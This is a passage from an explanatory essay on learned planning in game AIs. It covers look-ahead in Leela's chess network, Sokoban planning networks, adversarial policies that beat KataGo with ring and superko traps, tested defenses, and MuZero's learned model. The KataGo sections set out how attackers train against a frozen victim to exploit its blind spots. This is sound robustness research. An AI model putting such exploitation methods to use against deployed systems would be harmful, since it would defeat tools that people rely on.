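2. Run it on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece moved, where that move no longer works.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board.
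4. See how far the probability of the correct move falls.

A large fall means the answer depended on what the network stored there. The researchers picked alterations that changed Leela's output a lot but the weaker network's very little, to avoid measuring cues that any chess network would detect.

They measured the fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the follow-up's target square at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's target square also mattered, as expected. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

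The researchers also found one route this information takes. Transformers pass information between squares through components called attention heads, and one head often carried it from the follow-up's square back to the square of the first move. Cutting that single connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe slightly more complex than a linear one identified the follow-up's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

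These experiments show that Leela's choice of move in these puzzles depends on information about a later move. But the puzzles were specially selected. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Perhaps the network has learned a family of sacrifice patterns that include the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play per puzzle, while a real search compares several.

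Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, addressed this last gap with 609 puzzles that have two roughly equal solutions. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one solution often raised the probability of the other solution's first move, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, up to seven plies from the current position, although those of the fourth were faint.

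Other results in the same paper favor the pattern explanation. Different heads mattered depending on the geometry of the puzzle and whether it ended in checkmate. Cruz concluded that the experiments can't settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

The difference matters less than it seems for the question of limits. Setting Leela to a single visit eliminates the programmed search, but the chosen move can still depend on information about moves several plies away, which a classical engine searching one ply doesn't have.

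### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Leela's internal look-ahead is much less dependable than an explicitly programmed search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the same network's final output stage to its earlier layers, which shows the move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

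When the team repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles, the look-ahead seemed to work normally. The errors arose in the last layers, which shifted probability toward safe moves. About 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed, and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

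Leela's network appears to contain both look-ahead and stored patterns, and patterns that suit ordinary games can override a correct calculation. The programmed search usually corrects the resulting errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on these puzzles, 93% of its visits on average went to the correct move.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe an even simpler mistake by a newer Leela network. White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the mating move's probability to 91.7%. A classical engine would find this mate with a one-ply search, with or without the g2 pawn.

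Lin and colleagues broke the network's computation into smaller features and traced which of them led to each candidate move. They could follow how it detected that a bishop supported the mating square and that a rook did not defend it. Across many positions, the 100 most influential features for the top move and for the runner-up overlapped by only about 7%. The network seems to assess candidate moves side by side instead of stepping through a tree. Researchers can partly read this kind of planning with enough work, but they have found no equivalent of a depth setting.

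### Planning in Sokoban without planning code

The clearest evidence for learned planning comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban with no search and no written or separately learned model of the rules. The network takes in the board and outputs the next step. Unlike Leela's network, it has a memory, because it carries the activations of its three layers over from one step to the next. It runs those layers three times per step.

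Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network often replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

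The researchers then tested whether these routes controlled what the network did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations so that they represented the long route. Changing the last layer's activations made the network take the long route in 98.8% of cases when the route was the player's path, and in 80.6% when it was a box's path. Changes in random directions had this effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

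They also made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level. The routes became more accurate during the wait, and the network solved more levels. This is hard to explain if the network only looks up stored patterns, because waiting would give it nothing new to look up.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Some groups of activations each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. Learned weights extend a route by copying the value to the next square along. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it so that another route can replace it. When the researchers wiped the memory of the activations that store routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared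 with 10.5% when they wiped a smaller group of other activations. When they strengthened the weights that extend routes, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

This account suggests that the network works out where a long series of pushes leads by repeatedly applying small patterns. Each weight stores one such pattern, roughly that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Nobody has produced an equally detailed account of Leela.

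Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. They point out that training penalized every step, while the values inside the network do not depend on a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes, but only because they connect first. The criterion it uses therefore differs from the objective the programmers set, although the difference is harmless and the network's "goals" are still routes for boxes on a grid.

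The Sokoban network has no programmed search to limit, so restricting its planning would mean restricting the network itself, for example by giving it fewer layers. This may not work if the network has memory. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks with and without memory between steps. Those with memory did better in every setting, and the shallow ones among them seemed to make up for planning less at each step by continuing the calculation over later steps. The networks in AlphaZero and Leela carry no activations from one position to the next, so the number of layers does limit how much they can plan in a single evaluation.

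## Go positions that learned evaluation misjudges

The programmed search usually corrects the mistakes of Leela's chess network. But researchers have found Go positions that strong programs misjudge so badly, and for so many moves, that even an enormous search often doesn't help.

### Move 78

Learned evaluation showed an early weakness in March 2016, in the fourth game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Lee had lost the first three games and seemed to be losing this one when he played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the center of the board. A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that the program had put the chance of this move at one in ten thousand.

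AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes tweets in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point. The estimate dropped sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo resigned at move 180.

The low probability helps explain why the search had no good reply ready. Under the PUCT rule, with the constant of 1.5 from the earlier example, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.015 after 10,000 visits to the position before it. The search would rarely explore such a move unless the alternatives seemed no better. But it can still choose a move with a low prior. Google gave the same one-in-ten-thousand figure for AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, which commentators admired.

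Once Lee had played move 78, its prior no longer mattered, because the next search started from the position after it. AlphaGo still took eight more moves to detect the damage, so the value network must have been wrong as well. The team member said it was hard to tell which weakness had caused the loss. One loss was also too little evidence to tell whether the position was a rare accident or one of a kind that the program would always misjudge.

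### Capture, liberties and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes it off the board. The opponent can never capture a group that encloses two separate empty points, because a stone placed on either would have no liberties. Players call a group dead if it is still on the board but cannot avoid capture.

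A player may pass instead of placing a stone. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after White gets a few points to make up for moving second.

Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one curls around and joins itself, forming a ring with enemy stones inside. The ordinary rule of capture still applies, so the opponent has to fill every liberty inside and outside the ring to capture it. Rings are rare in normal games, but people have no particular difficulty with them.

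### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked systematically for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and many Go players, including professionals, use it to analyze their games. It learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, with some additions that speed up training. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network alone plays like a weak professional, and that the program is better than any human once it uses more than about 128 search visits per move.

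The attacking program, called the adversary, could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. In the games it could only place stones or pass. KataGo did not change during the attack. Staying the same in use is the sixth reason for calling engines tools. It makes an engine more predictable for its users, but it also lets an attacker practice against a fixed target.

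In self-play, both sides have the same blind spots, so neither is likely to exploit them. Wang and colleagues used victim-play instead. They trained a new network against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the new network learned only from its own turns.

They also changed the adversary's search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose good replies, which is why White had to ignore the +1.0 in the minimax example. The adversary's search picks its moves with a version of PUCT, but on KataGo's turns it draws a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's network. If KataGo is likely to blunder, the search can therefore choose a line that a good opponent would never allow.

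This treats KataGo as though it played without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game against the full KataGo and learn little. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Against the last version, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

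### The passing attack

The first successful adversary trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where most of the territory seemed to belong to KataGo. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too.

Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used in these games, the stones stay on the board and prevent the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo won three games in a sample of 250, although its value network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its final move in every game.

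KataGo's play is hard to explain as simply following human conventions, because Wang and colleagues had turned off its options for human-style play and its training had included the computer rules, which the network receives as part of its input. Wu estimated that exactly these rules applied in a few percent of the training games, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting versions with small differences that should not matter here, such as whether players may capture their own stones.

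The attack was easy to stop. It no longer worked when KataGo used 32 or more visits per move. The researchers also wrote a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. Deep Blue's designers had dealt with known weaknesses in a similar way, by adding terms to its evaluation. The rule for KataGo had a side effect, though. In some positions, whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass, but the patched KataGo had to play and lose the stones.

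### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the patched KataGo, it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring and then captured it. The attack worked just as well without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

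The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are less precise because they come from only 50 games each.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

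The adversary is a poor Go player. An author who was new to the game beat it, and it ranked around novice level on a public Go server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues had therefore not merely found a more efficient way to train a strong program.

In one typical game, KataGo searched 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began building a small group that was dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's encircling stones from the outside, while the supposedly dead group helped trap them from the inside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved those stones and won easily with a single move. According to the researchers, someone with a few months' experience might have found it. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of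 winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before.

To locate the error in the network, the team compared its activations on a position containing a ring with those on the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. The activations differed strongly in a few places at layer 26, with no comparable difference in earlier layers. A version of KataGo trained on ring positions differed from the original in the same places. This narrows down where the error arises but doesn't explain what the network computes there.

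### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero developed, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source program. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then playing on the KGS Go server. He even won after giving it nine free stones. With that handicap, a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other players later beat more programs the same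 way, including Tencent's FineArt.

A person can use the attack because it relies on a general kind of position. A player with no access to a program can therefore learn the method from another program's games and try it out. Many attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, depend on pixel changes too small for people to see.

### Why more search helps only partly

A search of this kind averages the network's estimates over many positions. Suppose the network's error in position i is b + εᵢ, where b is the same for every position with a ring, and εᵢ varies randomly from one position to the next. After n visits, the error in the average is

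b + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ) / n

Averaging n evaluations reduces the random part of the error, roughly in proportion to 1/√n if the random errors are independent. It doesn't reduce a mistake that the network makes in every position it evaluates.

The search can still detect the error if it reaches the capture. The written rules then take the ring off the board, leaving an ordinary position that the network evaluates as far behind for KataGo. Suppose the network gives +0.98 before the capture and −1 after it, and only 2% of simulations get that far. The average is then 0.98 × 0.98 − 0.02, or about +0.94, which gives KataGo no reason to defend.

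The computation needed to reach the capture more often grows quickly. If five moves look about equally good at each turn, there are 15,625 possible lines of six moves and 390,625 lines of eight. The network's evaluations do little to steer the search toward the line that leads to the capture, because they rate KataGo's ring as safe at every step.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of more search on ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. More search therefore improves KataGo's play, but the adversary that had trained against deeper searches set traps that took longer to play out. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 when an earlier adversary played KataGo with much less search.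 The researchers then gave KataGo 1 billion visits in each of five positions that it had lost with 1 million. It chose a losing move in all five.

The falling win rates in the table may overstate how much search helps, because the adversary modeled KataGo as playing without search throughout. It lost some games against KataGo with 1 million visits because it had delayed a capture, predicting that KataGo would not defend. In each of five such games that the team examined, the adversary found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search, and in some cases ten visits were enough.

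### Three defenses

After an early version of Wang and colleagues' paper appeared in 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. The training worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo used 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against networks that had practiced on rings, it won 47% of its games against the same version when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

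Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses more thoroughly. They expected Go to be a favorable case for defense because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker has few possible moves, and becoming harder to exploit should not conflict with playing well. They wanted a program that would avoid blunders a person could easily avoid, and that an attacker with little training could not reliably beat.

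| Defense | Successful attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 KataGo) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 KataGo) | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring and gift positions (May 2024 KataGo) | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
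| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic attack by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's own training provided the first defense. By the end of 2023, the program had trained on ring positions more than twice as much as the version that Wang and colleagues had beaten, and Wu had added new examples as players found them. The original adversary was then trained further, using 8% as much computation as the defense. Its win rate against the defended program rose from 0% to 92% with only a slightly different ring.

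Another adversary, trained with 6% of KataGo's computation, found the gift attack, which needs no ring. Go has a rule, called superko, against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but superko forbids it, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake although its network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and the sacrifice would gain it nothing even without the rule. The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more.

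For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained the two sides in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. With 256 visits, the defender soon beat the adversary it was practicing against in more than 95% of games. But each new adversary found another variation of the attack that changed the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it. A person would barely notice these changes and would find the variations about equally easy to defend against.

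The adversary from the ninth round had trained with 26% as much computation as the defender. A separate adversary, which had never played the defender's earlier versions, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so this defense, combined with more search, did help against an attack that used less training computation.

The third defense was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points in each layer, so information spreads across the board gradually. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can connect distant points in a single layer. They estimated that the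 program played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

Even with twice as many visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attack trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. So convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still do better.

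### Self-play, or a few missing lessons

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. When a program trains only against itself, its opponent always has the same strengths and misjudgments. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, it is unlikely to attack one when playing the other side, so it may never learn that rings can be lost. This would explain why so many programs share the weakness. In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program trains on only a tiny fraction of possible games.

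The evidence for this explanation is mostly that the others have failed. It also can't account for everything, because the second defense included many lost rings in training and the network still failed on slightly different ones. The trouble may lie partly in how neural networks generalize, as Tseng and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test whether this would produce a safer Go program.

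A more optimistic view is that the program has a small number of flaws and can learn to avoid them. Apart from the gift attack, nearly all the attacks that worked reliably used rings. Defending against any one attack takes little computation, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defenses. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this training might eventually make KataGo require too much computation to exploit. Tseng and colleagues also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient, if researchers find ways to generate them with less computation.

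The existing experiments support the pessimists, since every defended program lost to a new attack, usually one that took much less compute than training the program. But they don't show that this would continue indefinitely. The newest network tested was from May 2024, and KataGo's training run was still under way, so the win rates above may not apply to the networks in use in 2026.

### A wrong score without a new goal

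These failures show that a learned evaluation can be extremely confident and completely wrong, even in a program far better than any person at ordinary play. KataGo lost because it misjudged who was winning. Its objective was still to win at Go, and its search still contained only Go positions, generated by exact rules, so the losses don't show that KataGo is more of an agent than a classical engine.

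An inaccurate evaluation only makes a program worse at reaching its objective; it does not give the program plans for anything outside the game. Even if KataGo was in effect pursuing a high value estimate instead of a win, classical engines pursue material in the same way.

The adversary is a slightly better candidate for an agent. Every node in its tree is also a Go position, but its search uses a copy of one opponent's network to find lines in which that opponent will make mistakes. This weakens the fourth reason for calling engines tools, that the search is confined to the problem, because the opponent's weaknesses are now part of the problem. However, the adversary can use this information only to choose where to put a stone.

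KataGo's errors matter to people who use it as a tool, even if the program is in no sense an agent. Karnofsky's argument relied on a user who can look at a recommendation and reject it. A player who asks KataGo to analyze one of these games may see a 99% chance of winning for the side that is about to lose its largest group. The player can see the danger on the board, because people find rings easy to judge. A user given a DNA sequence that is supposed to cure cancer, as in Yudkowsky's example, would have no such independent check.

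## MuZero: a learned model in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules written as code. Programmers can do this for chess, but nobody can write a function that returns the exact state of a kitchen after a robot opens a drawer. Old Atari video games raise the same problem, because a program that plays from the screen has no rules to search with. Researchers use 57 of these games as a standard test. Until 2019 the best programs for them were model-free, meaning they learned which actions tend to earn points without predicting what each action leads to.

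Other researchers had tried to build programs that learned the missing rules from experience. Most of these programs predicted future screens, or compressed each screen into numbers from which they could reconstruct it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) argues that such models use most of their capacity on details that may not matter, and that generating whole screens during a search takes too much computation. The paper's program, MuZero, predicts only what the search uses: the reward for a move, the value of the resulting position, and a probability for each move from there.

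### Three functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks that learn together:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

(The raised numbers count steps ahead of the current position and are not powers, except on the discount γ below.)

The representation function h turns the observations o, such as recent board positions or screens, into a hidden state s⁰. The dynamics function g, which replaces the written rules, takes a hidden state and a possible move a and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f returns move probabilities p and a value v, like AlphaZero's network, but takes a hidden state as input instead of a board.

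In chess, a hidden state is an 8-by-8 grid with 256 numbers for each square, or 16,384 in total. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. The network may come to store the white queen's position somewhere among them, but no particular number stands for it, and the program has no function that turns a hidden state back into a board. The program runs h once per search, on the real position, and after that the search uses only hidden states.

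### Training over five steps

AlphaZero's network learns from one position at a time, while MuZero learns from short stretches of play. The training program picks a position from a saved game and applies h to it. It then applies g five times, using the five moves that the players actually made next, and compares the predictions with what happened. The loss is

l = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

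where lʳ, lᵛ and lᵖ measure the errors in the predicted reward, value and move probabilities. The targets are the real reward u, a value target z, and the fractions of visits π that each move received when the program searched that later position. For example, p³ has to match the result of the search that the program ran three moves later in the real game. The last term discourages large parameters, as it does in AlphaZero.

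In board games, z is the final result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward term because nothing happens to the score before the end. An Atari game can last half an hour and award points throughout, so there they used ten steps of real rewards followed by an estimate:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

Here ν is the value that the search found ten steps later. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The team set it to 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Correcting an estimate with a later one is the temporal-difference idea that Samuel used for checkers.

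Training uses the error at each step to adjust all three functions, so a wrong value prediction five moves ahead can change how h encodes the starting position. But no term in the loss compares a hidden state with the real board, or with the hidden state that h would produce from the real board five moves later. The loss also covers only five steps, although the search can look further ahead.

### The search

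Each simulation has the same stages as in AlphaZero, including a version of PUCT for selecting moves, but the program runs g and f once each to create the new node. For each move it also stores the predicted reward and the next hidden state, so it doesn't have to compute them again.

The update is more complicated than AlphaZero's because rewards can arrive along the way. If a path has l moves, the estimated return from its k-th hidden state is

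Gᵏ = rᵏ⁺¹ + γrᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rˡ + γˡ⁻ᵏvˡ

This is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards on the rest of the path and the value at its end. Here is a made-up path of three moves in a maze game. The hidden states have two numbers each instead of thousands, and γ is 0.9 to make the discounting easy to see.

| Step k | Move | Hidden state sᵏ | Predicted reward rᵏ | Return from here Gᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
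| 0 | None (h encodes the screen) | (0.2, 0.9) | None | 2 + 0.9 × 25.2 = 24.68 |
| 1 | Left | (0.4, 0.7) | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 28 = 25.2 |
| 2 | Up | (0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 |
| 3 | Up | (0.9, 0.3) | 10 | v³ = 20 |

The calculation runs from the bottom row to the top. The new node is at step 3, where f estimates that the player will collect another 20 points. The move that led there earns a predicted 10, so the return from step 2 is 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Repeating this for two more steps gives 24.68 for the current position. The program then uses these returns to update the running averages of the moves on the path. It does all this without interacting with the game, since every number after the first hidden state comes from the learned model's predictions.

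In chess, with no rewards along the way and γ equal to 1, the calculation is the same as AlphaZero's.

Atari scores cause one more problem. PUCT adds a move's average value to an exploration bonus, which was between 0.13 and 0.25 in the earlier chess example. This works when values lie between −1 and +1, but next to an average of 24.68, let alone one of 24,000, the bonus would hardly matter. MuZero therefore rescales each average Q using the smallest and largest averages in the tree so far:

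Q̄ = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

If the averages run from 15 to 40, an average of 25 becomes 0.4. The programmers could have divided by the highest possible score instead, but they would have had to look up that score for every game.

### What replaced each use of the rules

AlphaZero's search used the written rules in three places.

| Task in the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Find the next position | Written rules | Dynamics function g |
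| Exclude illegal moves | Written rules, at every node | Written rules for the current position only; learned probabilities after that |
| Recognize a finished game | Written rules stop the search there and give the true result | No special treatment; f estimates the value and the search can continue |

Below the current position, the search can try illegal moves. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this does little harm because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. If the search does try one, g still returns a hidden state, but it was never trained on what that state should be.

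A simulation can also continue past checkmate, so the team trained the model as if a finished game went on unchanged and it should keep predicting the same result. The predicted value is then usually correct, but it is still an estimate. MuZero's learned model would also have to predict the effect of a capture, whereas KataGo's search could carry out the capture under the written rules and so expose its network's error about a ring.

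A grandmaster can still play out a line that MuZero predicts, but can't tell from the board what the search evaluated. It may have been a different position or something that matches no possible position.

### How much MuZero is told

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) wrote in *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the finished work, that the program masters its games "without needing to be told the rules". Journalists repeated the claim in various forms. Kahn (2020) was more careful in the *Fortune* article *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I*, writing that the program can learn a game even if it doesn't know the rules at the start.

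MuZero's search has no access to the rules beyond the current position, but MuZero plays its games in an environment that enforces them. In chess, this environment is a program containing the same rules that AlphaZero used. It provides the legal moves in the current position, the board after each move, and the result when the game ends. In Atari, the game software provides the screens and the points. MuZero is like a beginner who has not been taught the rules of chess and must learn them from a website that rejects illegal moves and announces the result.

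The designers also used their knowledge of the games. They laid out the hidden states for chess as an 8-by-8 grid and described each move to the network by the squares it connects. AlphaZero's chess network received the last eight positions, but MuZero receives the last 100 so that it can predict draws correctly. This number matches the rule that a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The current position alone does not show how close the game is to this limit.

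### Value equivalence

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016), a DeepMind paper from three years before MuZero, had already tried planning with a model whose states don't have to match anything real, on a simpler task. Its network estimates the value of a situation but doesn't choose actions. It encodes the situation as a hidden state, moves this state forward several steps with a learned model, and adds up the predicted rewards and a final value, much as in the worked example. Training reduces the squared difference between this total and the total reward in the real environment.

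The predictron only has to get the total right. Silver and colleagues pointed out that such a model could track enemies' positions but ignore their shapes and colors, or cover a whole corridor in one step. In tests on random mazes and a simulated pool table, the predictron made more accurate predictions than ordinary networks. One test was to mark every square that a simple maze-walking program would visit. The predictron built up the route from the starting square, often adding several squares in one step, although its training examples showed only finished routes.

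Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, later worked out exactly what this kind of model has to get right. Take a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number. The Bellman update of v is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

where E is the average over the actions a that the policy might choose in state s and the states s′ that might follow. It is one step of looking ahead: the immediate reward plus the discounted number at the next state. A learned model has its own version of the update, T̃_π, which uses the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if T̃_π v = T_π v for every policy and function in those sets. It can predict the wrong next state as long as the number attached to that state is right.

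Two chess positions, both with White to move, differ only in whether one white pawn is on a2 or a3. In both, White can give checkmate at once by moving a rook to e8.

| What the model has to predict | Pawn on a2 | Pawn on a3 | Can one hidden state stand for both positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's best move | Rook to e8 | Rook to e8 | Yes |
| Result after that move | White wins | White wins | Yes |
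| The pawn's square after that move | a2 | a3 | No |
| Effect of advancing the pawn two squares | It reaches a4 | The move is illegal | No |

If White always plays the mate and the model has to predict only the move and the result, it can merge the two positions without making its predictions worse. The third row adds another function that the model has to predict correctly, and the fourth adds a policy that doesn't always play the mate. Either addition forces the model to distinguish the two positions.

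Grimm and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Every added policy or function can only reduce the set of value-equivalent models, and with enough of both, only a perfect model of the environment remains. For instance, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free entries in its table of transition probabilities. If the model must give correct updates for 4 sufficiently different policies and 5 sufficiently different functions, at most 200 degrees of freedom remain, and with 10 functions none remain.

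They also compared value-equivalent models with ordinary models trained to predict the next state, using small tasks such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models mostly led to better decisions, especially when the researchers limited the models' complexity. A small model has to omit some details, and training for value equivalence lets it omit those that don't affect the decision.

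A second paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), showed that a model can be good enough for perfect planning and still be quite unlike its environment. Its only requirement was that each policy have the same long-run value in the model as in the environment. Many different models can meet this condition even for all possible policies, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the environment. One of the paper's models of the four rooms contained many diagonal moves, which the real rooms don't allow, but the errors canceled out, so every policy still had the right value. A model can also predict anything about parts of the environment that never affect the rewards, such as the background of an image.

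For MuZero the guarantee is weaker. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, a small MuZero loss implies a small error of this kind, but only for the program's current policy. The result about perfect planning requires correct values for every policy that always picks the same move in a given state. A search has to consider moves that the current policy would hardly ever make, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the model's values are correct for those moves. The researchers also trained MuZero to predict the values of its own earlier policies, which somewhat improved its median Atari score in training runs much shorter than the original ones.

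### The results of 2019 and 2020

In chess and shogi, MuZero reached the same level as AlphaZero when both used 800 simulations per move. In Go it became slightly stronger, although it used a smaller network for each evaluation, with 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. AlphaZero's network evaluates every board from scratch, but Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that MuZero's hidden states may store calculations that later steps can build on. If they are right, MuZero may do some of its planning in the sequence of hidden states as well as in the programmed search.

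Researchers convert Atari scores to percentages, with random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. The strongest model-free programs in the comparison were R2D2 for long training and LASER for short training.

| Program | Frames of play in training | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
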